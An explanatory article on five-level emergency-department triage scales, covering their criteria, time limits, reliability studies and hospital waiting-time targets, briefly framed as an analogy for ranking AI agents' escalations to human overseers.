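# Severity, Maximum Waiting Time and Resource Need as Ranking Criteria: Five-Level Triage Scales and AI Agents' Requests for Human Attention

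## Three reasons to attend to one case before another

Triage is the sorting of cases on arrival to decide which to attend to first. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and the practice dates from the French revolutionary wars of the 1790s. In a modern emergency department, an experienced nurse usually sorts the patients, most often into five levels. The four most influential scales are the Australasian Triage Scale, the Manchester Triage System, the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale and, from the United States, the Emergency Severity Index. Level 1 is the most urgent in all four, but the scales define their levels differently. The first three set a maximum waiting time for each level. The Emergency Severity Index sets no waiting times. Nurses using it first judge whether a patient is in danger, then separate those who are not by the number of tests and treatments they will probably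 need.

People who supervise AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, now face a similar sorting problem. An escalation is a request or alert that passes a decision from an agent to a person, the overseer. One overseer may be responsible for many agents, some of which stop and wait for a reply while others continue working. Escalations form a queue because they arrive at unpredictable times and each takes time to read and decide.

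Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues note in *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* (2011) that triage is unnecessary without a queue. Emergency departments nearly always have one. FitzGerald, Jelinek and colleagues explain in *Emergency department triage revisited* (2010) that a hospital can forecast roughly how many people will come, but not who will come next or how ill they will be. They add that queues have grown, partly because demand has risen and partly because of "access block", in which patients who should move to a ward stay in the emergency department because no ward bed is free.

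According to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024), the training manual for Australian triage nurses, most assessments should take two to five minutes, and most patients arrive without a known diagnosis. The nurse watches how the patient walks, talks and breathes, asks what brought them in, checks airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness, and looks for anything in the history that raises the risk, such as blood-thinning drugs or very old age. If any of this shows a need for immediate help, the nurse stops the assessment and assigns the level. Otherwise the nurse bases the level on the single most urgent feature. How busy the department is should not affect the level.

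The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023) state that triage does not aim at a diagnosis. A triage level is therefore often based on a suspicion, and it can change. The nurse should triage again if the patient gets worse in the waiting room or new information comes in.

Triage levels are deliberately coarse. The Australian scales grew out of observing what triage nurses did with new arrivals, and FitzGerald and colleagues list five distinct actions. The nurse called a doctor at once and started resuscitation, gave the patient to the next free doctor, put the file at the front of the waiting list, put it in its ordinary place on the list, or encouraged the patient to seek help elsewhere or at another time. They argue that the scale should have only a handful of levels because there are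 only a handful of possible responses. A finer score would distinguish patients whom the staff would then treat the same way.

### Severity, urgency and resource need

Forero and Nugus's *Literature Review on the Australasian Triage Scale (ATS)* (2011) gives the most careful definitions of the reasons for moving a patient up the list. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine, the professional body for emergency doctors in Australia and New Zealand, commissioned the review.

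Forero and Nugus's glossary defines severity as the extent to which organs, bones or muscles have been damaged or the body has stopped compensating for what is wrong with it. Urgency is how quickly someone must see the patient to start treatment and prevent deterioration or further pain and suffering. Because this definition includes suffering, pain alone can make a case urgent even when delay would do no lasting damage. Forero and Nugus treat acuity, the word that most scales use for their levels, as a synonym for urgency.

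Their fourth term, complexity, covers both the difficulty of the patient's problem and the resources needed to solve it. The resources matter more for a queue, and "resource need" is a plainer name for the staff time, testing and treatment that a case will take. In an escalation from an AI agent, severity corresponds to potential harm, urgency to the time until harm, and resource need to the effort that the overseer must spend.

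Forero and Nugus complain that some people use these words interchangeably, and examples are easy to find. Farrohknia and colleagues define triage as the rating of clinical urgency, then say a few sentences later that the scales adjust waiting times to the severity of the condition. *Modern Triage in the Emergency Department* (Christ, Grossmann and colleagues, 2010) defines triage as an assessment of severity. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) uses "acuity" for a combination of physiological stability, risk of deterioration and, among stable patients, predicted resources. *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) Guidelines* (Bullard, Musgrave and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes "high risk" from "high acuity". In its example, a patient who has been through a dangerous accident but is stable on arrival gets level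 2, yet should not displace people at lower levels who are in more distress.

Using the terms loosely often does no harm, because the criteria tend to rise and fall together. Severely ill patients usually need help soon and take a lot of work. When researchers tested an early Australian scale at Ipswich Hospital in Queensland, the nurses' urgency ratings tracked separate measures of severity, as well as deaths, time in hospital and use of resources. But these are tendencies across thousands of patients. A triage nurse has to rank the particular people in the waiting room, and any one of them can be very high on one criterion and very low on another.

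Consider first a patient with terminal cancer, an example from FitzGerald and colleagues. Few conditions are more severe. The patient needs comfort, dignity and privacy, but an hour's wait will hardly alter the outcome, because no treatment will alter it much either. Urgency depends on what a delay would cost, and so on whether prompt treatment can do any good. (If the same patient came in with very severe pain, the Australasian guidelines would call for treatment within ten minutes, since relief of suffering counts.)

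A teenage boy with suspected testicular torsion is close to the opposite case. In torsion, the testicle twists on its cord and cuts off its own blood supply. This endangers the testicle rather than his life, but surgeons may be unable to save it unless they untwist it soon. The Australasian guidelines place suspected torsion in category 2, with a limit of ten minutes, alongside acute stroke and severe blood loss. Safer Care Victoria's *Testicular Torsion* (2025) includes the real case of a 15-year-old who came in with sudden pain. An ultrasound pointed to torsion, but before the result was available a urology review had concluded that torsion was unlikely, and the hospital sent him home. When he came back three days later, the tissue had died, and surgeons removed the testicle. The mistake was one of diagnosis, but a long enough stay in a waiting room could have done the same damage.

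The third patient, from the Emergency Severity Index handbook, is a 22-year-old with normal vital signs who has had pain in the lower right abdomen since early morning. The patient shows no sign of immediate danger but, according to the handbook, will probably need laboratory tests, intravenous fluids, a computed tomography scan and perhaps a surgeon's opinion before anyone can decide whether to send them home. A 42-year-old who feels well but has lost an inhaler is just as stable and needs only an examination and a prescription. The index puts the 22-year-old at level 3 and the 42-year-old at level 5. Abdominal pain of this kind may turn out to be appendicitis, so the need for tests partly reflects a danger that nobody has yet excluded. This is one reason why resource need is hard to isolate from the other two criteria in practice.

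Suppose all of them arrive together and one doctor is free. The doctor would see the cancer patient first if ranking by severity, and the boy first if ranking by urgency. Resource need cannot settle the order until someone decides whether needing more should move a patient up or down. The Emergency Severity Index ranks stable patients who need more above those who need less. Many hospitals also run a "fast track", a separate area that treats and discharges simple cases quickly, so the person with the lost inhaler may well leave first. Both arrangements are sensible, but they use resource need in opposite ways. Severity and urgency do not have this ambiguity, since nobody proposes seeing a patient first because the case is less urgent.

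Forero and Nugus conclude that the Australasian scale should describe only urgency, and that severity, complexity and workload need separate measures. The designers of the Emergency Severity Index took a different view, at least for patients in no immediate danger.

### Wrong levels and disagreeing nurses

Undertriage means placing a case at a less urgent level than it warrants, and overtriage means placing it at a more urgent one. According to the Australian training manual, undertriage puts the patient at risk, while overtriage puts the other waiting patients at risk. Undertriage is easier to notice, because staff can identify a patient who collapses in the waiting room, whereas someone who waited twenty minutes too long because another patient was overtriaged may never find out.

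This helps explain why the usual advice leans towards overtriage. Under the Australasian guidelines, clinicians should take a cautious approach when in doubt. But a department that put everyone at level 2 would be back to seeing patients in order of arrival. Christ and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 13,554 children whom nurses sorted with the Manchester system. The nurses' triage level matched the researchers' reference standard for only 34% of the children, with 54% overtriaged and 12% undertriaged.

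Such figures depend on the reference standard, and researchers have not agreed on one. FitzGerald and colleagues doubt that a "correct" level exists for any individual patient. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as whether the patient was admitted to hospital, whether the patient went to intensive care or died, and how many resources the visit consumed. Most of these are closer to measures of severity or resource need than of urgency. The Emergency Severity Index handbook notes that some level 1 patients, such as those with dangerously low blood sugar or a severe allergic reaction, may go home the same day once treatment has worked. A study that judged triage by hospital admissions would count them as overtriaged, although a delay of minutes could have killed them.

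A more modest test is whether two nurses give the same patient the same level. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two nurses each triage the same 100 patients and agree on 60. If they would have agreed on 30 by chance, given how often each nurse uses each level, kappa is (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.43. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Christ and colleagues call values below 0.2 poor, 0.2 to 0.4 adequate, 0.4 to 0.6 satisfactory, 0.6 to 0.8 good, and anything higher very good. These labels are conventions, and "adequate" seems generous for triage decisions.

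Many studies instead report a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, so a split between levels 2 and 3 lowers the score less than a split between levels 2 and 5. Weighted and unweighted values are not comparable, and papers often report only one. A high kappa also doesn't show that the nurses are right, because two nurses who share the same misconception about torsion will agree perfectly.

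Measurements of agreement (kappa) helped settle how many levels a triage scale should have. Christ and colleagues report kappas of 0.19 to 0.38 between triage staff and experts on three-level scales, compared with 0.68 for a five-level scale.

### Where the four scales come from

The five levels come from two Australian hospitals. Box Hill Hospital in Melbourne introduced a three-category system in 1976 and later extended it to five. Ipswich Hospital adapted it in 1985 and added what FitzGerald, who wrote a doctoral thesis on triage, calls an urgency test, in which the nurse had to complete a sentence: under reasonable circumstances a medical officer should see this patient within seconds, minutes, an hour, hours or days. In 1994 the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine adopted the scale as the National Triage Scale and replaced the looser wording with fixed waiting times. Forero and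 Nugus later found no study that directly validated those times. The college renamed it the Australasian Triage Scale in the early 2000s.

According to the 2026 review *Manchester Triage System*, about 20 senior emergency doctors and nurses in Manchester thought triage in the city was chaotic, so they devised the Manchester system as a single method for all of its emergency departments and published it in 1996. They had no plans to extend it beyond the city. FitzGerald and colleagues consider it a descendant of the Australian scale, with flowcharts added to make nurses' decisions more consistent. The Canadian scale followed in 1999, after its designers studied the National Triage Scale.

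Two American emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, conceived the Emergency Severity Index in 1998, and two university hospitals began using it the following year. It has five levels like the other scales, but Wuerz and Eitel based it on a new model of triage. The model first estimates the patient's stability and risk of deterioration and then, for stable patients, the resources needed to decide where they go next. The Emergency Nurses Association, which has owned the index since 2019, says 94% of emergency departments in the United States use it.

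## The Australasian Triage Scale: how long may this patient wait?

An Australian triage nurse ends the assessment by completing the sentence "This patient should wait for assessment and treatment no longer than…" (Forero and Nugus). The scale has five possible answers, called categories. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine (ACEM) sets a time limit and a percentage for each category in its *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023). The table takes its category names from the *Waiting times overview* by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), the national health statistics agency.

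| Category | Name in official statistics | Maximum wait | Share of patients who should start treatment within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resuscitation | None (immediate) | 100% |
| 2 | Emergency | 10 minutes | 80% |
| 3 | Urgent | 30 minutes | 75% |
| 4 | Semi-urgent | 60 minutes | 70% |
| 5 | Non-urgent | 120 minutes | 70% |

The time limit applies to each patient, while the percentage applies to the department as a whole. If doctors reach 80% of Category 2 patients within ten minutes, the department has met its threshold, although one in five of those patients waited longer than the scale allows. New Zealand uses the same scale, and *Emergency department triage*, a page from its public health service, Te Whatu Ora, explains that staff cannot always meet the times because the number of patients and the seriousness of their conditions fluctuate.

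Under the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's guidelines, waiting time runs from the first recorded contact between the patient and the staff, usually until a doctor first sees the patient. It can also end when a nurse first sees the patient, if the patient will see only nurses working under a doctor's supervision, or when someone begins an approved treatment protocol. For reporting, the rules in the Aristotle Metadata Registry, an online catalogue of data definitions, define "immediate" as two minutes or less. The same rules exclude patients who left before anyone treated them, which probably removes some of the longest waits from the statistics.

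### What puts a patient in each category

Category 1 is for immediate threats to life, such as a stopped heart, a prolonged seizure or fewer than ten breaths a minute. Category 2 has three criteria, and a patient needs to meet only one. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Australasian Triage Scale*, the table that triage nurses train with, joins them with a capitalised "OR".

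The first criterion is that the patient could die or suffer organ failure if not treated within ten minutes of arrival. The second is the need for a treatment that works much better if it begins within minutes, such as a clot-dissolving drug or an antidote. Someone who has swallowed a poison may meet this criterion while still feeling well at the triage desk. The third is very severe pain from any cause. The moral reason given is that "humane practice" requires relief within ten minutes.

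Categories 3 and 4 repeat these criteria with longer limits and milder wording. "Imminently life-threatening" becomes "potentially life-threatening" and then "potentially serious", while very severe pain becomes severe discomfort and then discomfort. A patient who has had a seizure but is now alert belongs in Category 3, and one with a sprained ankle in Category 4. A few entries have little to do with the patient's physical state. A child at risk of abuse goes in Category 3. A patient with a severe behavioural disorder who is about to become dangerously violent goes in Category 1, although the danger may be to staff.

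These are all versions of urgency, but Category 4 also has a different kind of criterion, "significant complexity or severity", which covers patients who will probably need complex tests, specialist advice or a hospital bed. Its wording does not mention delay. A patient who could safely wait two hours but will need a lot of work therefore moves from Category 5 to Category 4, which cuts the maximum wait from two hours to one. Forero and Nugus's example of high complexity with low urgency is an older person with a broken limb, who may need a physiotherapist, an occupational therapist and a social worker before it is safe to go home.

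Moving such patients up could be justified, because long work-ups that start late finish late, and a patient who needs a ward bed occupies space until one is free. But the guidelines do not include this argument, and the criterion conflicts with Forero and Nugus's advice that the scale describe urgency alone. ACEM kept the criterion when it revised the guidelines in 2023.

Category 5 is for minor and chronic conditions and for requests such as medical certificates and repeat prescriptions, so the person with the lost inhaler belongs here. Its two-hour limit is only a standard of service, and a graze, for example, isn't expected to heal worse if a nurse cleans it five minutes late. For Categories 1 to 4, the college's guidelines assume that the patient's outcome may suffer if the wait exceeds the limit.

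Under the rule that the most urgent feature decides, the patient's limit is the smallest of the limits attached to any of the features:

patient's limit = min(limit of feature 1, limit of feature 2, …)

The scale therefore does not add findings together. On a literal reading, three Category 4 findings leave the patient in Category 4, and a single Category 2 finding outweighs any number of reassuring ones. This makes the rule quick and cautious, but it also makes overtriage easy, since one misread sign is enough to raise a patient's category. The guidelines leave some room for judgement by describing the lists of signs as indicative only and forbidding nurses to assign a category on vital-sign measurements alone. If a patient has both physical and behavioural problems, the nurse should choose the highest category that fits the two together.

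### A 70-year-old with abdominal pain

Suppose a 70-year-old man walks in at 14:00 with moderate abdominal pain. He has vomited twice but is not dehydrated, and his vital signs are normal. Vomiting without dehydration is a Category 4 feature, and so is the likely need for a complex work-up. But abdominal pain in anyone over 65 is a Category 3 feature, even with no other signs of danger, so he goes in Category 3 and a doctor should see him by 14:30.

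A 30-year-old with the same symptoms would go in Category 4 and could wait until 15:00. The 22-year-old with possible appendicitis could go in either category, depending on whether the nurse rates the pain as moderate or "moderately severe", and that rating can change the maximum wait by 30 minutes.

At 14:20 the man is still in the waiting room when his skin turns clammy and the pain spreads to his back. Both changes are Category 2 features. Clammy skin is a sign of poor circulation, and the pain now suggests a leak or tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The nurse triages him again, records the new category with the time and the reason, tells the senior doctor in charge and takes him straight to a treatment area.

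Under a strict reading of the scale, he is already late. The guidelines measure the wait from arrival and have no provision for restarting it when a patient gets worse, so his ten minutes ran out at 14:10, when he still looked like a Category 3 patient. This does not affect his treatment, because the staff act at once anyway. But if the hospital counts him under his new category, its figures will show a missed target even if a doctor reached him within a minute of the change.

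Now suppose that he had stayed stable and that one doctor becomes free at 14:25, when he has five minutes left. A woman in Category 4 with a sprained ankle arrived at 13:27 and has two minutes left. He ranks first by category but second by time remaining. Under ACEM's policy, departments should meet their thresholds progressively from Category 1 to Category 5, which favours him, but neither the policy nor the guidelines has an explicit rule for such a case. The scale does not require staff to see patients in order of deadline.

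If the higher category always goes first, patients in the lowest category can wait for as long as more urgent patients keep arriving. The foreword to Forero and Nugus's review describes such "extensive delays" in Category 5 as a potential misuse of the scale. Staff preferences also affect waits. Forero and Nugus cite Dutch, Taylor and Dent (2008), who found that patients with fractures, dislocations or palpitations waited less time than matched controls, while patients with dizziness, constipation or back pain, three of the complaints that staff most disliked, waited longer. A maximum waiting time still allows staff to make such choices, provided no patient waits longer than the maximum.

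Under the policy, departments that are overcrowded or cannot move patients to wards should also protect performance in the more urgent categories, unless "potential severity" or the efficient streaming of cases would make better use of the staff. Severity and resource need can therefore affect which patient is seen next when the department is under most strain, but they should not affect the patient's triage category. Under the guidelines, departments should keep fast-tracking, at least for children and older people, separate from the triage decision.

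### Evidence for the limits

Forero and Nugus found no direct validation of the waiting times, but they did find indirect support, since the categories correspond to conditions in which time is known to matter. A direct test would have to show, for example, that Category 3 patients do worse after 40 minutes than after 20. Such a test would be hard to run because no hospital would delay patients at random, and patients who wait too long in ordinary practice differ from the rest, because they came on a busy night or because someone judged that they could wait. The limits based on humane practice are even harder to test, since a patient left in severe pain for an hour may recover just as well as one who got relief in ten minutes. The benefit of the shorter wait is less time in pain, which would not show up in studies of deaths or admissions.

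The same review reported that outcomes generally differed little between Categories 3 and 4. This is a potential problem for the scale because those two categories held 76% of Australian emergency patients in 2024–25, and the permitted wait doubles between them. One possible explanation is that nurses cannot tell the two groups apart. Forero and Nugus found that nurses applied Categories 1 and 2 more reliably than the lower ones, although most of the Australian studies predated national triage training. Another is that triage works. If Category 3 patients are at greater risk and doctors see them sooner, earlier treatment could bring their outcomes close to those of Category 4 patients. Outcome data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. One study in the review, by Doherty and colleagues, did find significant differences in deaths per emergency visit between Categories 2, 3 and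 4.

Later evidence has more to do with consistency than with the limits themselves. Green, Dawber and colleagues (2014), in *Emergency department waiting times*, analysed 5.8 million emergency visits in Australia in 2009–10 to find out whether some states and territories were really faster than others. The unadjusted mean wait was 38.5 minutes in New South Wales and 65.7 minutes in the Australian Capital Territory. Once the researchers had adjusted for hospital type and patient mix, and allowed the effect of triage category to vary from place to place, the differences were no longer consistent, and a state could be quick with one category and slow with another.

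The researchers also found that triage differed widely between states. Nurses put fewer than 40% of patients in the categories that call for treatment within 30 minutes in New South Wales and Victoria, but more than 50% in Queensland. Clinicians and officials at a national workshop attributed this to differences in how nurses triaged, not to sicker patients in Queensland. The researchers suggested that, without consistent national training, nurses had drifted from the definitions over two decades. These explanations are informed opinion, since nobody had the same patients triaged in different states. If they are right, a patient allowed to wait 60 minutes in Melbourne might have been allowed only 30 in Brisbane.

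It is hard to learn about long delays from routine records. For their separate analysis of Categories 2 and 3, Green and colleagues excluded Category 2 patients who had waited more than two hours and Category 3 patients who had waited more than three, about 44,000 in all. They reasoned that anyone whose treatment could wait that long had probably been put in the wrong category. That may often be true, but a study of whether the limits protect patients would need to include those cases.

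In 2023 the college's guidelines still described the lists of signs for each category as based on research "where possible" and on expert consensus. They call the link between the time limits and patients' outcomes an "assumption". Few doctors would question that link for stroke or cardiac arrest, but there is much less support for the exact limits of 30 and 60 minutes for a broad mixture of patients.

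### When the limit is also a hospital target

Australian governments also judge hospitals by the share of patients in each category whose care began within the limit. According to AIHW's *Emergency department care*, public emergency departments received 9.1 million visits in 2024–25, and 67% of patients were "seen on time". The share was 100% in Category 1, after rounding, and 68% in Category 2. In 2015–16, it was 77% in Category 2 and 74% for all patients, according to the Productivity Commission's *Report on Government Services 2026*. With the 2024–25 mix of patients, departments that exactly met all five of ACEM's thresholds would have seen roughly 75% on time.

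The median wait was 18 minutes, but one patient in ten waited about two hours or more. Large public hospitals (AIHW's group A) saw 63% of patients on time, against 89% in the residual group, "other hospitals". Medical Forum's *WA emergency departments creaking under capacity needs* reports that only 29% of Category 3 patients in Western Australia were seen within the 30-minute limit.

For Category 2, the national figure means that roughly half a million patients waited more than ten minutes. It does not show whether they waited eleven minutes or ninety, or whether any came to harm. A low figure also does not prove that a department is badly run. ACEM blames rising demand, staffing that has not kept pace and a shortage of free hospital beds, and a triage nurse can do little about any of these.

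The ACT government has adopted ACEM's thresholds as formal targets. Canberra Health Services (2026) reported that between July and December 2025 the territory's emergency departments saw 99% of Category 1 patients on time, 60% of Category 2, 46% of Category 3, 62% of Category 4 and 84% of Category 5. Only Category 5 exceeded its target. Someone who came for a repeat prescription was more likely to be seen on time than someone with a suspected heart attack. This is because a ten-minute limit is much harder to meet than a two-hour one and Category 5 patients are few, not because staff put the prescription first.

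A target of this kind can still distort the order in which staff see patients. The on-time share counts each patient only as on time or late, so once a Category 3 patient has waited 31 minutes, extending that wait to three hours does not lower the figure further. A manager who cared only about the figure would send the next free doctor to someone with two minutes left and leave the overdue patient waiting. Staff may also be tempted to assign a less urgent category, because a patient seen after 45 minutes counts as late in Category 3 but on time in Category 4.

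Funding can create the opposite incentive. Green and colleagues point out that the mix of triage categories affected funding in some parts of Australia, so departments' incentives varied by location. They cite British research in which performance targets led to gaming, but their own data cannot show that any nurse changed a category for such reasons.

Canberra Hospital is a documented case of a simpler method. The territory's Auditor-General found that someone had deliberately manipulated the hospital's records to improve its emergency department's reported performance, according to conclusions reprinted by the local news site Riotact. A passage of the report read out in the territory's parliament dates the manipulation to between 2009 and early 2012 (ACT Hansard, 2013). iTnews' *Canberra Hospital embroiled in data scandal* reports that 11,700 records were altered, about 6% of those in the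 department's system. One executive admitted making changes and told investigators that nothing else had "worked to achieve benchmark targets". The ACT Government finished correcting the waiting times in August 2012.

The altered records may have affected research too. Green and colleagues' data cover July 2009 to June 2010, within the period of the manipulation, and their article draws on a 2011 report that predates the correction. In those data, the ACT had the longest average wait in the country across all patients but the shortest for Category 2, at 7.5 minutes. This pattern may have an innocent explanation, but comparisons of hospitals on these figures are reliable only if staff enter accurate times.

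Forero and Nugus saw a case for separating the waiting limits from measures of a hospital's performance, partly because departments have little control over how advanced an illness is when the patient arrives. ACEM's current policy still links the two. Forero and Nugus suggested judging departments instead on measures such as how long patients wait for pain relief, how long heart attack patients wait for treatment to reopen the blocked artery, and how many people leave without care. Hospitals could manipulate those figures too, but doing so would give nobody a reason to change a patient's triage category.

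## The Manchester Triage System: symptoms that set a time limit

A nurse using the Manchester system looks for particular signs and symptoms, called discriminators. Each discriminator belongs to one of five levels, and the level sets the time limit, so the nurse does not have to judge directly how long a patient can wait. The designers wanted a method that different nurses could reproduce and an auditor could check afterwards.

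### Reading down a flowchart

The nurse first matches the patient's main complaint to a flowchart. Most studies count 52 flowcharts, including two for major incidents, and recent versions have 53. Some cover a symptom, such as headache, and others an event, such as a fall. One is called "worried parent". Each chart lists its discriminators from most to least urgent, and the nurse reads down to the first one that the patient has. *Emergency Triage* (Mackway-Jones, Marsden and Windle, 2006), the second edition of the system's manual, calls the method "reductive". The nurse starts by treating every patient as level 1 and lowers the urgency only by ruling out the more urgent discriminators.

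A nurse might triage a 45-year-old woman who has had chest pain since the previous evening. The 2006 chest pain chart starts with airway compromise, inadequate breathing and shock. She is talking normally and her skin is warm and dry, so the nurse moves on to level 2, which has four discriminators: severe pain, cardiac pain, acute shortness of breath and an abnormal pulse. Cardiac pain is classically a dull, gripping pain in the centre of the chest. Her pain is sharp, on one side and bearable. She is not breathless, and her pulse is regular at 96.

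Level 3 begins with pleuritic pain, a sharp, localised pain that gets worse with breathing, coughing or sneezing. She has this, so the nurse stops there and needs to record only three things (chest pain, pleuritic pain, urgent). The usual waiting limit is 60 minutes. The nurse does not try to work out whether the cause is a strained muscle or a clot in the lung. This chart treats any adult pulse above 100 as abnormal, so five more beats a minute would have put her in level 2, with a limit of ten minutes.

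Nurses can override the chart if they record a reason. Many charts have a "risk limit", a level below which the nurse may not place a patient until the necessary observations are complete. For example, a nurse cannot place a crying baby below level 2 until they have excluded every discriminator in levels 1 and 2. Even so, audits in Portugal found that triage took 30 to 60 seconds on average.

Some patients fit several charts. Someone who feels ill and has a headache and a stiff neck could go through "headache", "neck pain" or "unwell adult", and the designers wrote the charts so that all three lead to the same level. Souza, Chianca and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, tested 361 Brazilian nurses on 28 written cases. Success in choosing the discriminator explained 77% of the variation in how often nurses got the level right, compared with 16% for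 the flowchart. This supports the design, but the nurses agreed least on the discriminator. Kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.78 across the choices. Agreement may be lower with real patients, because nurses have to find the signs themselves.

### What the general discriminators measure

Six general discriminators apply to every complaint. The table shows how the 2006 edition used them, which illustrates the method but is not current guidance. According to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Manchester Triage System Update Letter* (2021), the Manchester Triage Group no longer supports its earlier editions, and many of their algorithms could put patients at the wrong level.

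| Discriminator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life threat | Threatened airway, failing breathing, no pulse, shock | | | |
| Haemorrhage | Rapidly fatal unless stopped | Heavy despite firm pressure | Slight despite firm pressure | Any other bleeding |
| Consciousness | Seizure in progress; unresponsive child | Otherwise altered | Unconscious earlier | |
| Temperature | | Adult above 41°C, child above 38.5°C, anyone below 35°C | Adult above 38.5°C | Above 37.5°C |
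| Pain | | Severe | Moderate | Milder but recent |
| Acuteness | | | | Began within the past week |

A patient with none of these, and none of the chart's specific discriminators, goes in level 5.

Life threat and haemorrhage come closest to measuring urgency. The haemorrhage levels depend mainly on whether pressure stops the bleeding, because a patient who is still losing blood has less time. Consciousness and temperature measure severity, since they show how far the body has moved from normal but not when harm will follow. Pain is also graded by intensity, but it counts towards urgency if urgency includes the need to relieve suffering.

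Acuteness measures how long ago the problem began. Mackway-Jones and colleagues argue that someone who has had a problem for more than a week can wait up to four hours without clinical risk, provided no other discriminator is present. They admit that this is "slightly more controversial" than treating a sudden onset as a warning. Their argument relies on how the illness has behaved so far, so it could fail if a long-standing condition is about to get worse.

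The Manchester system therefore turns several signs of severity into time limits. But it includes some specific discriminators because speed matters. The notes to the dental chart place a knocked-out tooth in level 2 because putting it back quickly improves the result. Like testicular torsion, a knocked-out tooth is urgent but does not threaten the patient's life.

The designers included pain to change what they saw as poor practice, knowing that it would move many patients to a more urgent level. A nurse can give painkillers at triage and then lower the level if they work. The manual notes that patients may exaggerate their pain to be seen sooner, and it recommends a "pain ruler" that combines a score with a description of how much the pain interferes with normal activity. If a patient reports ten out of ten but can do everything as usual, the nurse should consider what else may be affecting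 the score.

### Where the limits come from

The Manchester limits run until the patient's first contact with a treating clinician. From level 3 downwards, they are exactly double the Australasian ones.

| Level | Name and colour | Manchester limit | Australasian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate, red | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 2 | Very urgent, orange | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 | Urgent, yellow | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
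| 4 | Standard, green | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 5 | Non-urgent, blue | 240 minutes | 120 minutes |

The third edition of the Manchester Triage Group's manual, *Emergency Triage*, explains how the group arrived at these numbers. After forming in 1994, the group reviewed the scales hospitals already used and printed four as a representative sample. All four hospitals saw the most urgent patients at once and the next group within 5 to 15 minutes. Their limits for less urgent patients varied more. One hospital had a limit of 60 minutes and another a range of 30 to 60, two had limits of two hours, and only one had a limit of four hours. The group identified the common values, and national meetings of emergency nurses and doctors used this work to agree on a scale for the United Kingdom.

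The limits therefore originally summarised existing practice and were not based on findings about patients who had waited too long. The group itself describes the times as locally set and "influenced by politics as much as by medicine", particularly at the lower levels.

The second and third editions give the same five limits. The Advanced Life Support Group's *Emergency Triage, 4th Edition* was due out in January 2026. *Manchester Triage System*, a review published that August, still gives a range of 0 to 240 minutes, but its literature search ended in January, so it may describe the previous edition.

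Both sets of limits could be safe, because a limit can be stricter than it needs to be and the two systems put different patients in level 3. Under the Australasian scale, the 70-year-old with moderate abdominal pain had to see a doctor by 14:30, but a 30-year-old with the same symptoms could wait until 15:00. In the Manchester system, moderate pain leads to level 3 at any age, so both can wait until 15:00 unless the nurse finds a more urgent discriminator.

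Neither limit came from a comparison of shorter and longer waits, so neither is evidence of when waiting becomes dangerous. The agreement on ten minutes at level 2 is not independent confirmation either, because the British scale followed earlier work in Australia and Canada.

Mackway-Jones and colleagues say that staff should take patients by level, and by time of arrival within a level, regardless of how much time is left before the limit. But they allow exceptions. When few doctors are on duty at night, for instance, a doctor may see a few "quick" cases before starting on a long one at a more urgent level. Resource need can therefore affect which patient the doctor sees next, even though it isn't in the flowcharts.

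### Tests in Rotterdam, The Hague and Lisbon

Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues (2017), in *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, analysed 288,663 patients from three emergency departments. Each department contributed a year of consecutive arrivals between 2010 and 2012. One is at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam with many complex cases, and another is at Maasstad, a teaching hospital in the same city. The third, at Fernando Fonseca in Lisbon, receives many people with minor complaints who cannot easily see a family doctor.

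A panel of specialists devised a reference standard with three categories. The high-urgency category, matching Manchester levels 1 and 2, included patients who had very abnormal vital signs or severely reduced consciousness, died in the department, or went to intensive or high care, as well as adults who had emergency surgery within four hours. The middle category, matching level 3, included patients who needed a hospital bed, intravenous treatment or a nebuliser. The last category, matching levels 4 and 5, included everyone else.

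In the table, sensitivity is the share of high-urgency patients nurses placed in level 1 or 2. Specificity is the share of all other patients they placed in levels 3 to 5.

| | Erasmus MC | Maasstad | Fernando Fonseca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: sensitivity | 47% | 72% | 87% |
| Adults: specificity | 94% | 87% | 84% |
| Adults: undertriaged / overtriaged | 12% / 27% | 6% / 44% | 14% / 34% |
| Children: sensitivity | 65% | 66% | 83% |
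| Children: specificity | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| Children: undertriaged / overtriaged | 6% / 44% | 4% / 50% | 4% / 37% |

At Erasmus MC, more than half of the high-urgency adults were first given a time limit of an hour or longer. The researchers suggest that complex patients are harder to triage. The Lisbon result probably looks better than it should, because that hospital had no data on emergency surgery or high-care admissions. Some patients the nurses missed may therefore not have been counted as high-urgency. The researchers also assumed that unrecorded vital signs were normal.

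To compare age groups, they used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the two measures:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [(1 − specificity) / specificity]

A value of 1 would mean that the triage level carried no information about urgency. The value for adults was about 35 in Lisbon and 14 at Erasmus MC. It was lower for people over 65 than for younger adults in all three hospitals, and the drop was larger for those over 80. Children had lower values than adults in two of the three hospitals.

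The flowcharts do not explicitly take age into account, which may be part of the problem for older people. Older people are also more likely to have a serious infection without a fever, or to be too confused to describe their symptoms. One study in *Manchester Triage System* found that older patients who screened as high-risk on a separate test were three times as likely to die within 30 days as other older patients at the same triage level.

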